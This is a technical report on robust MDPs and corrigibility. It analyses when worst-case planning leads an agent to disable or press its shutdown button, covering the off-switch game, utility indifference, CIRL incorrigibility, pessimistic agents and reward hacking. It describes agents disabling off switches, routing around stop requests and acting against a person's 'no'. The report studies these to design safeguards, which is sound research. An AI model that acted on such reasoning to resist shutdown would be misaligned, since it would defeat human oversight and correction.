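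The reduction also requires nature to keep drawing new kernels, which describes many deployments poorly. Whether a company has a shutdown button, for example, doesn't change from one step to the next. If nature draws the kernel once and keeps it, memory helps the agent, as it did with the two servers, and the average is no longer enough. Grand-Clément notes that this version is intractable in general, even when the distribution is known and there are only two possible kernels.

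### From a worst case to a penalty

The dual formula also gives a bound that a planner can compute without searching for the worst distribution. The Lipschitz constant of V, written Lip(V), is the largest difference in value between two states per unit of distance between them. If the price λ equals Lip(V), the adversary never gains by moving probability, because the charge is at least as large as the drop in value. The inner minimum is then V(s) itself, which gives

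worst case ≥ E_P[V] − ρ · Lip(V)

In the server example, Lip(V) is 10 when all distances are 1 and 50 when "ok" and "fail" are 0.2 apart. The bound gives the exact worst-case values, 9.1 and 7.1. It can also be very loose. If "slow" and "fail" are 0.05 apart and the other distances are 1, Lip(V) is 120 and the bound is 3.6, but the true worst case is 8.55. The gap arises because the steepest drop starts from "slow", which has only 0.1 of probability to move.

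Subtracting a penalty like this resembles regularization, which in statistics means penalizing a model for being too sensitive to its data. Derman and Mannor prove that in a distributionally robust MDP, a policy's worst-case value is at least its average value across the estimated kernels minus κ times the radius. The factor κ depends on the policy and the state but is at most βγR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max bounds the size of each reward and β is a constant. A planner can therefore compute ordinary values and subtract the penalty to get a lower bound on the worst-case value, without solving a robust problem.

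The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the upper limit on κ is 90 × R_max, while the highest possible return is 10 × R_max. At a radius of 0.11, the penalty is about as large as that return.

Subtracting the upper limit on κ doesn't change how an agent behaves, because the limit is the same for every policy and the same policy still scores highest. The one-step bound has the same drawback. If a planner replaces the exact worst case in the Bellman equation with E_P[V] − ρ · Lip(V) and uses the same radius everywhere, every action in every state loses the same amount, so the policy that was best without robustness is still best.

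The exact worst case can lead to a different choice. Suppose "ok" and "fail" are 0.2 apart, and the agent can wait instead of sending the job. Waiting leads with certainty to a state worth 8, which is at distance 1 from all the others.

| Action | Nominal value | Exact worst case | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the job | 9.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Wait | 8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

An agent that plans with the exact worst case waits, but one that plans with the Lipschitz bound sends the job, as it would with no ambiguity set. A developer could truthfully report a certified worst-case return even though the ambiguity set has not made the agent more cautious.

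### Current algorithms and their limits

When the states fit in a table, a planner can use robust value iteration, but the computing time rises steeply with problem size. Grand-Clément and Kroer calculate that for Wasserstein balls over N kernels, with S states and A actions, the standard approach takes time proportional to N^3.5 A^3.5 S^4.5, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by about 23. Their alternative improves the policy and the adversary's kernel in small steps that need little computation, without solving each round exactly. Its time grows as N A^2.5 S^3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the states multiplies it by about 11, although high precision takes longer to reach. In their experiments, it was at least twice as fast as value iteration on problems with 10 states, 30 actions and 30 kernels, and the advantage grew with problem size.

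Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that raises the return. Wasserstein balls make this difficult because the worst kernel depends on the policy and can switch abruptly after a small adjustment. Hafsi and colleagues find the slope of the return under each kernel that is currently worst, and use the lowest of these slopes to judge a proposed change. With finitely many states and exact calculations, their procedure never lowers the worst-case return and approaches policies that no small adjustment would noticeably improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

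One test of the method is a betting game with 11 states. In each round the agent sees how many of ten coins came up heads, then either abstains or bets on whether the next count will be higher or lower. The distance between two states is the difference in their number of heads. An ordinary agent abstains only when it sees five heads. The robust agent abstains in 5 of the 11 states at a radius of 0.5, in 7 at a radius of 1, and in all 11 at a radius of 2. In simulations, the more robust policies earned less when the coins matched the training model and did better when the coins were heavily biased.

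The other main tests are an inventory problem with 11 stock levels and a control problem with a single continuous variable. The control problem lies outside the assumptions of the theory. Hafsi and colleagues use a neural-network version of their method for it and do not prove that this version converges.

Huang and colleagues extend the theory to states with many continuous dimensions. They train a generative model once on recorded transitions, use it to propose next states, and prove bounds on the error for a given amount of data. Their proofs assume that every next state has a probability density above some positive minimum in the nominal model, so they don't cover the server example, where a possible outcome never occurs in training. For each proposed next state, their Wasserstein method has to search the entire state space for the inner minimum. When a neural network represents the values,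 that search is hard in many dimensions, and missing the minimum makes the result too optimistic.

Data can be a tighter limit than computing time. Derman and Mannor give a radius at which, with a chosen level of confidence, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's average return under new kernels. The radius shrinks very slowly as data accumulates. With 10 states and 2 actions, halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many observations. Like the guarantee for shields, this one does not cover deployment shift, because it assumes that the new kernels come from the same distribution as the training kernels.

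## Does planning for the worst case make an agent leave its off switch alone or disable it?

The adversary in a worst-case plan changes probabilities only to lower the agent's return, so its effect on shutdown depends on whether that return is lower when the agent is off or when it keeps working. In the simplest model, shutdown is a transition in the environment to a permanent off state that gives no reward. That state is worth 0, which is the lowest value any state can have if no reward is negative.

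*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes a "fail state" that gives no reward and leads only to itself. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the example of a fallen robot that cannot recover. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves that when the model includes fail states, the worst kernel in a total variation ball never raises the probability of a state with positive value. If it did, the adversary could send the extra probability to a fail state instead, which would lower the agent's return without moving further from the nominal kernel. The off state fits the definition of a fail state, so these methods treat shutdown the same way they treat a fall.

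### The button example

The calculations on the following example, and on its variants below, are this reference's own. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, which gives a return of 1 unless someone shuts it down first. The nominal probability of that is p. It can also disable the button at a cost of c, which gives 1 − c for certain. If the adversary can change the probability of shutdown by up to ρ, the robust Bellman equation values leaving the button alone at

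min over q within ρ of p of [ (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 ] = 1 − p − ρ

An ordinary agent disables the button when p is greater than c. A worst-case agent disables it when p + ρ is greater than c. With p = 0.05, c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, only the worst-case agent disables it:

| Action | Ordinary value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Disable it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The effect is larger when shutdown would cause the agent to lose more return. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step. Its expected return is about 91, compared with 100 if nobody can shut it down, so an ordinary agent would give up as much as 9 in return to disable the button. If the ambiguity set has a radius of one percentage point, the worst-case chance of shutdown is 1.1% per step. That lowers the worst-case return to about 48, and an agent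 planning for the worst case would give up as much as 52.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that the possibility of human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal that an agent treats as settled. This gives the agent an incentive to act only if it has a worthwhile way to reduce that possibility. In the button example, operators can deter an ordinary agent by setting the cost c above 0.05, but they must set it above 0.15 to deter a worst-case agent.

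Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed and convex s-rectangular set, a memoryless policy that is robustly optimal from every starting state is also an ordinary optimal policy for a particular kernel in the set. Here, the worst-case agent acts like an ordinary agent that believes the chance of a press is 0.15.

### When disabling the button might fail

So far the adversary could not affect the attempt to disable the button. Suppose instead that the attempt could fail and lead to shutdown, with a nominal probability of 0 and a worst-case probability of 0.1. In the worst case, disabling is then worth 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 and leaving the button alone is still worth 0.85, so the worst-case agent now leaves it alone.

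More generally, let ρ_L be the radius for leaving the button alone and ρ_D the radius for disabling it. The agent disables the button when

p + ρ_L − ρ_D > c

If the two radii are equal, they cancel out, and the worst-case agent makes the same choice as an ordinary one. If ρ_D is larger, the worst-case agent sometimes leaves the button alone when an ordinary agent would disable it.

A designer could try to exploit this by making the set especially wide for tampering, but would have to identify every form of tampering in advance, the same difficulty that defeats explicit penalties. The protection could also disappear as the agent learned more about its switch. With the numbers above, the agent disables the switch once ρ_D falls below 0.05.

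The shape of the ambiguity set can matter as much as its size. In a contamination set, the adversary can replace a fixed fraction of every next-state distribution with any distribution, so shutdown can follow any action. If that fraction is 0.1, leaving the button alone has a worst-case value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and disabling it has a worst-case value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent leaves it alone.

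*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes contamination sets for including transitions that could not happen in one step, and restricts the adversary to neighboring states. If disabling the button removes every direct route to the off state, this more realistic set raises the value of disabling to 0.9, and the agent makes the less safe choice of disabling it.

### When being off is worth more than working

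An agent that gets negative reward whenever it is on, like the one Gunter and colleagues discuss, has an incentive to seek shutdown. Suppose that working gives a return of −1, being off gives 0, and someone will shut the agent down with probability 0.5. The agent can also press the button itself, for a total return of −0.55. An ordinary agent waits, because its expected return from waiting is −0.5. With an ambiguity set of radius 0.1, the probability of shutdown could be as low as 0.4, which lowers the expected return from waiting to −0.6, so the worst-case agent presses the button.

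In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell uses a one-step model to describe the problem. The agent can disable the switch and act, leave the switch on and act, or shut itself down. Leaving the switch on leads to one of the other two outcomes, so its value lies between theirs and it can never be strictly the best option. Almost any fixed reward function therefore makes the agent either dangerous or useless.

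Adding an ambiguity set to this model makes the problem worse, because worst-case planning strengthens whichever incentive the objective already contains. Let D be the size of the difference between the return from working and the return from being off, and suppose the agent can disable the switch or shut itself down without penalty or risk of failure. If working is worth more, the agent gains pD by disabling the switch, which rises to (p + ρ)D in the worst case. If being off is worth more, it gains (1 − p)D by shutting itself down, which rises to (1 − p + ρ)D in the worst case.

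For most objectives, an agent probably has an incentive to stay on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that only a very particular reward function would make an agent choose a state that leads only to itself, such as shutdown.

Pessimism about the task can also reverse the incentive. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1 and finishing the task gives 1, with no discounting. If eight steps remain under the nominal model, carrying on is worth 0.2, so an agent that plans with that model has a reason to avoid shutdown. If twelve steps remain in the worst case, carrying on is worth −0.2, so a worst-case agent has a reason to seek shutdown.

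Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about shutdown requests from models in which nobody has made one. A request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that takes this into account may prefer to stop. Worst-case planning can help if the model contains a state worth less than being off. Suppose that after a request, carrying on earns 1 with probability 0.97 and causes damage worth −10 with probability 0.03. An ordinary agent values carrying on at 0.67 and keeps working. With a radius of 0.1, a worst-case agent plans for a 0.13 probability of damage, values carrying on at −0.43, and stops.

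This requires the designer to have included the damage in the model and given it a suitably negative reward. If the reward function treats the damage as harmless, the off state has the lowest value again. (An agent that is unsure of its own goal is a separate case.)

### Taking shutdown out of the return

A natural reply to these calculations is that the adversary uses shutdown only because shutdown changes the agent's return. If the designer removes that effect, uncertainty about the button should give the agent no incentive to touch it.

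*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. When an operator interrupts, a fixed interruption policy chooses the action in place of the agent's own policy. A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

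One of their examples shows what can happen otherwise. With γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 at each step, for a total of 1.8. It can also move through a second state and earn 1 at each step, for a total of 2 if an operator doesn't interrupt it there. If the chance of interruption is at least 0.5, entering is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that plans for interruptions never enters. An ordinary planner that expects interruptions 10% of the time would still enter, but a worst-case planner with the same nominal model and a radius of 0.4 would stay out.

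Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions can depend on how its learning algorithm scores actions. Q-learning scores an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. A forced halt therefore does not lower the score, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, so it learns that some states lead to interruptions. It becomes safely interruptible if its updates instead use an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

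The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it covers temporary interruptions but not a permanent off state. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly.

Recording forced halts as actions keeps shutdown out of the nominal kernel, but that is not quite enough for a worst-case planner. If the off state is still in the list of states with a value of 0, an adversary choosing from a total variation or Wasserstein ball can still assign probability to shutdown. The designer has to remove the off state from the planning model or change its value.

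Utility indifference changes what it is worth. Soares and colleagues give the agent its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction f if somebody does. For each initial action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[ U_N | no press, a ] − E[ U_S | press, a ]

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so the probability of a press does not affect its expected utility, and it will not give up any utility to change that probability. Once someone presses the button, f is a constant that no later action can affect, so the agent still has a reason to shut down properly.

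In the button example, the correction makes shutdown worth 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 for every p and ρ, while disabling it is worth only 1 − c, so the reply is correct in this case.

### Where indifference breaks down

The correction has to be accurate. If it falls short, so that shutdown is worth 1 − ε, the worst-case agent disables the button when (p + ρ)ε is greater than c, the loss from disabling it. With p = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the agent leaves the button alone as long as ε is below about 0.67, so the correction only has to cover a third of the loss from shutdown. But if c is only 0.001, ε has to be below about 0.007, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary agent. Soares and colleagues note that near-indifference may be enough when manipulation carries a large penalty, and that it has to become more exact as the penalty shrinks. A larger radius ρ also requires a more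 accurate correction.

A correction that is exact in the nominal model can also fail in other models in the set. Suppose the designer fixes the value of shutdown at 1 because finishing the task is worth 1 in the nominal model, but the task is worth only 0.6 in another model. The worst-case agent is guaranteed only 0.6 if it leaves the button alone. Pressing the button subtracts 0.1 but guarantees 0.9, so the agent presses it. To prevent this, the designer has to calculate the correction separately for each model, so that the probability of a press doesn't affect the agent's value in any of them.

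If disabling the button doesn't lower its return, an agent that is exactly indifferent to shutdown values disabling the button and leaving it alone equally. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties between policies with the same worst-case return by comparing their returns under less hostile transition kernels. That does not help here, because the two actions have the same value under every kernel.

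Exact indifference can also create new incentives. Soares and colleagues show that their agent acts as if nobody will press the button. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because its assumption that nobody will press the button now implies heads. They call this "managing the news". Worst-case planning can make it more attractive. If the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, watching guarantees an expected payoff of only 3, while the agent still expects 10 from building the arm, so the arm's advantage grows from 5 to 7.

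Thorstad describes a later approach by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In small grid worlds, these agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly the maximum number of coins possible for each length. Thorstad objects that such an agent keeps choosing short runs even when a longer one would let it do far more.

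Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its off switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery and will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey shutdown commands.

Planning over an ambiguity set can make an agent that is indifferent to shutdown more likely to disable its off switch as a side effect. Suppose one route leaves the button's cable intact and returns 0.98 in the nominal model but only 0.9 in the worst case, while another cuts the cable and returns 0.95 for certain. An agent that plans with the nominal model takes the first route, while a worst-case agent cuts the cable, even though the chance of shutdown plays no part in its decision.

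## Does pessimism about its own goal make an agent defer to people?

So far the agent has known its reward function and been unsure only about its environment. An agent that is unsure what its operators want can learn about its goal from a shutdown request.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision. An agent has a plan whose value to a person is u. The person knows u and the agent does not, but the agent wants whatever return is best for the person. It has three options:

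- act without asking, which bypasses the off switch and returns u
- switch itself off, which returns 0
- propose the plan and wait, after which the person either allows it, for a return of u, or switches the agent off, for a return of 0

If the person always decides correctly, waiting returns u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is strictly greater than both if the agent thinks positive and negative values of u are both possible. For example, if the agent considers every value from −10 to 5 equally likely, acting is worth −2.5, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth about 0.83.

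The agent gains from waiting because the person's decision depends on u. If the switch went off at random, waiting would again never be strictly best. An agent certain of u also gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person might make a mistake.

The result also requires that the agent already be trying to maximize the person's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as a difficult open problem. Asking the person must have no downside, and the person's decision must be the agent's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source may disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

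The agent may wait for the person's decision even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In one version of the game, the person allows a plan of value u with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/b)), so mistakes are rare when the plan is very good or very bad, and more common when b is larger. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2b. With σ = 4 and b = 2, it waits if it expects the plan to be worth between −4 and 4.

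More uncertainty therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to wait. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that adding uncertainty beyond that makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

### Replacing the prior with an ambiguity set

The calculations in this subsection are original to this report. Suppose the agent has no prior over u and knows only that it lies between −10 and 5. The person makes the wrong decision with probability 0.1, whatever u is. Waiting returns 0.9u if u is positive and 0.1u if it is negative. For comparison, the first column below assumes a uniform prior.

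| Option | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −2.5 | −10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0.42 | −1 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes expected return waits. Under maximin return, the agent switches itself off, because even a reliable person might allow a harmful plan. Under minimax regret, it waits, because switching off could mean missing a gain of 5, while waiting yields at most 1 less than the best option.

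More generally, let u lie between −L and G, with both L and G positive, and let ε be the person's error rate. Then:

- acting has a worst return of −L and a largest regret of L
- waiting has a worst return of −εL and a largest regret of ε × max(L, G)
- switching off has a worst return of 0 and a largest regret of G

Under minimax regret, waiting is therefore the best single option as long as

ε < min(L, G) / max(L, G)

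In the example, waiting is no longer the best choice once the person is wrong half the time. The limit is much lower when the possible gain and loss differ greatly. If the plan could lose 100 or gain 5, the agent switches itself off once the error rate exceeds 5%. If it could gain 100 or lose 5, the limit is also 5%, but above it the agent acts without asking. An agent that can randomize waits with some probability whenever the error rate is below one half. In the original example, it waits with probability 10/11 and otherwise switches itself off.

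An agent that maximizes its worst-case return never strictly prefers waiting to its other options, whatever the range of u. If the lowest possible u is negative, switching off is at least as good as waiting, and if it is positive, acting is at least as good. With a fixed error rate, every option has its lowest return at the lowest u, so the agent behaves as if it were certain of that value and has no reason to ask.

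This changes if the adversary has to choose among beliefs about u instead of fixing its value. If those beliefs form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the uniform prior, with distance measured by the difference in u, the worst-case value of waiting is about 0.42 − 0.9ρ for small ρ. A maximin agent therefore still defers to people by waiting if ρ is below about 0.46. If it is more pessimistic about its goal, with a larger ρ, it switches itself off instead of deferring.

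The effect of widening the ambiguity set also depends on the model of human error. If the person makes mistakes less often as the stakes rise, as in the formula with b, the regret from waiting never exceeds about 0.28b, however wide the set is. Under minimax regret, the designer can then widen the set without weakening the case for waiting, whereas with a fixed error rate a wider set can eliminate that case.

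*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes how automated systems use minimax regret to make decisions for users whose utility functions they know only partly. But an agent's choice under minimax regret can depend on options it doesn't take, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains.

Suppose the agent in the example gains a bolder version of the plan but cannot ask about it. The bolder version returns 4u if u is positive and −20 if u is negative. Its largest regret is 20, so the agent does not choose it. But having this option raises the largest regret to 15.5 for waiting and 15 for carrying out the original plan, so an agent that would have waited now carries out the original plan without asking.

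### Whether the agent accepts the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth only 0.5 more, even if her answer is always right, so the assistant books without asking if her error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

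Minimax regret is more tolerant in this case. The largest regret is 10 for booking and 90ε for asking, so the assistant asks as long as the error rate ε is below about 11%. A maximin assistant would never make the booking. Neth also points out that agents that give special weight to the worst case may avoid information, because the possibility of being misled counts for more in their decisions.

An agent that asks a person for a decision may still not follow it. In the off-switch game, the person's decision takes effect automatically, but the coding agent receives a message and then has to choose what to do. Neth calculates that if Alice's error rate is 2% and the assistant is free to choose after hearing her answer, it will make the booking even if she says no.

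An agent that minimizes regret has the same problem if it replans after hearing the answer. Because Alice might have made a mistake, her refusal does not rule out any value of u. The largest regret is 10 for booking and 90 for not booking, so the assistant books. In the earlier example, where u lies between −10 and 5, the same reasoning makes the agent stop. An agent that replans complies only if the largest regret from carrying on exceeds the largest regret from stopping. A policy fixed in advance avoids the problem, since "ask and do as the person says" has a largest regret of only 90ε.

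Repeated decisions give an agent another reason not to shut down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which the person rejects the agent's first proposal and tells it to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which an agent has to learn the person's utility function.) The agent learns that the proposal was bad, but it can idle for a round and then propose something else, which may be worth more than shutting down. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this version of the problem, because the person can then reserve "shut down" for when no other proposal would be worthwhile.

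The person may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent with private information may disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents that would each defer alone may not defer together when the value of their joint actions is not the sum of the separate values.

The way developers collect preferences can weaken deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the agent, since she may choose differently each time. An agent that treats this inconsistency as a high error rate has less reason to defer to her.

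### When the true goal is missing from the set

The agent can benefit from asking only if it thinks its plan might be harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a programming error can remove that possibility from the agent's reasoning. In the paper's example, an agent can carry on, stop for a reward of 0, or take a safe option earlier for a reward of 1. The correct reward for carrying on is 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent use 2 + 52θ instead.

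The faulty agent estimates the value of carrying on as either 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about θ can give it a reason to stop. When θ is 1, the person actually loses 50 if the agent carries on. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the person's average return by 2.5, while the most they can gain in any case is 2. The person's expected return is therefore negative, whatever orders they give.

Carey considers several repairs:

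- If the designer hard-codes the agent to stop on request, the person can get an average return of 0.9 by directing a correct agent to the safe option and stopping a faulty one. But if the faulty agent can route around the place where it would receive the request, it does so, because the person might stop it by mistake.
- A reward of 100 for shutting down makes the faulty agent stop, but it makes the correct agent shut down too, so the average return is 0.
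- A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the agent 0.01. It fails if avoiding the button earns the agent 0.01, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

Would a larger set help? With only 2 and 54 in its set, the faulty agent carries on under all three criteria. Suppose instead that it allows for an error of up to r in each value. Once r exceeds 2, the set includes negative values, and a maximin agent no longer carries on. Under minimax regret, with a person who errs 1% of the time, the agent waits when

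0.01 × (54 + r) < r − 2

This requires r to exceed about 2.6. The true value, −50, is 104 away from the faulty value of 54, so the set can restore deference even when it is much too small to contain the true value. It only has to include enough possible harm to make the person's answer worth having.

The criterion still matters. If the same error can affect the safe option, that option could also be worth less than 0, so a maximin agent switches itself off whether or not its reward function is faulty. This is no better than giving it a reward of 100 for shutting down.

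A larger set of rewards also can't repair an error elsewhere in the agent's model. In another of Carey's examples, the agent can't tell a good action from a bad one. It watches the person choose the good action, concludes that it has predicted the person perfectly, and then always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the agent would ignore shutdown instructions indefinitely. Every reward function in its set would give the two actions the same reward, because the model treats them as one.

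Carey concludes that designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He recommends a small, verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system, though the agent must also have no incentive to remove it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a maximin agent that does defer to people, because they give it an explicit rule for doing so. Its world-models predict rewards as well as observations, so it can be pessimistic about its goal and its environment together. At each step it does the following:

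1. It uses its history to update the probability of each world-model in its list.
2. It ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return in those models is highest. Call this return Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the mentor's return in that world, X.
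5. It lets the mentor choose the next action if Y is 0, or if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The number β determines the size of the set, as the radius does for a ball. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains two of them at β = 0.85 and three at β = 0.95. Unlike a fixed ball around a training model, the set can change as the agent learns.

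The main safety result covers events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case return of 0. The agent then chooses an action with a better worst case, or asks its mentor if there is none.

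Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of that model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, and the bound gives no protection at β = 0.95.

Disabling an off switch could be one of these events, and the designers would not have to define it. The result also suggests that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would ask its mentor when it first receives a request to pause. Obeying and ignoring the request are both unprecedented, so the agent gives every action a worst-case return of 0. If the mentor pauses, only obeying has a precedent.

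The protection depends on what the mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose the higher-reward action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Similarly, a mentor who usually stops on request but sometimes finishes the task first would set a precedent for finishing.

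Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists. They also assume that true rewards always exceed some positive minimum, which is usually false for an off state because its reward is usually 0. The safety result covers only events that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect. The agent is intractable unless its models are very simple, so a practical version would need approximations that might not preserve the guarantees.

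### Treating the reward function as evidence

The pessimistic agent starts with a broad list of possible worlds. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive uncertainty about the goal from the environment that the designer had in mind. They treat the reward function that the designer wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the true one:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true return in training of the behavior that the proxy produces)

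The number k measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior in training, the evidence can't distinguish between them, even if they assign different values to something that training never included.

The main experiment uses a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, and writes a reward function for a map with no lava. On a new map that has lava, a robot that takes the reward function literally drives through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design plans for the possibility that the designer might have wanted to penalize lava, and goes around. In a second test, two sensors whose readings matched in training give conflicting readings for some squares, and the cautious robot heads for a target that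 both sensors identify as one. Harder versions remove the explicit lava indicator, so the robot has to work from raw features. Inverse reward design substantially outperformed the literal approach.

Avoiding unfamiliar things, as in these tests, may not lead to compliance. A cautious robot has a reason not to tamper with its off switch if training never included tampering, but it has the same reason to avoid shutdown if training never included being off.

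Which of these matters more depends on how the planner measures the worst case. The evidence covers only differences between behaviors in training, so it fits equally well if the same amount is added to the reward for every behavior, and the planner needs a reference point. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several methods, including comparing each state with some baseline and taking the lowest reward for each state or for a whole run. If the baseline is the off state, shutting down is the safe choice when the robot is unsure. If the baseline is ordinary work, shutdown may look as risky as lava. Taking the worst case for each state separately has the same drawback as rectangular sets, because it can combine penalties that no single reward function contains.

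More recent work applies pessimism to language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. A language model can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) scores each answer by the lowest reward that any model in an ensemble gives it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism to choose among several sampled answers and proves that this helps in a simplified setting.

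*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative early training on fixed data made reward hacking worse in later online training, when the model produced answers unlike those in the original data. Conservative training here means keeping the model close to a reference model, which developers often assume will make later training safer. The experiments did not test shutdown, but they are a clear reason not to assume that an agent trained to be cautious will remain so when its circumstances change.

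## Can compliance be required in every model of the set?

An agent that maximizes its worst-case return stops on request only if stopping happens to pay. A designer can instead treat compliance as a separate requirement that no amount of task return can offset. The standard framework for this is the robust constrained MDP, in which a policy must keep a cost below a limit in every model of the ambiguity set. For shutdown, the problem is

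max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P), subject to C(π, P) ≤ δ for every P in 𝒫

where R is the task return and C is the probability that the agent ignores a shutdown request.

### Turning a request into a cost

The cost of an action in an MDP can depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to record whether a request has arrived. The designer can add a flag that works like this:

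1. The flag starts at "no request". It changes to "request received" when a genuine request reaches the agent, and it never changes back.
2. If the agent takes a task action while the flag reads "request received", such as editing a file or submitting a fix, it pays a cost of 1 and the flag changes to "request ignored".
3. After that, the agent pays nothing more. Actions that only wind down the work, such as closing a connection, are always free.

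Because the agent incurs the cost at most once, its expected total cost is the probability that it ignores a request. A designer could also assign a cost to every task action after the request. The expected total would then be at least that probability, so the same limit would be at least as strict. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add this kind of memory with a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and enters a bad state when the agent breaks a rule. Their adversary can react to the whole history, so the guarantee also covers faults that begin only after a request.

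The usual definition of a robust constrained MDP should be changed so that the shutdown cost is not discounted. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discounts costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, ignoring a shutdown request at step 300 would count as 0.049 of a violation, so an agent could ignore a fifth of the requests that arrive at that step and still meet a 1% limit.

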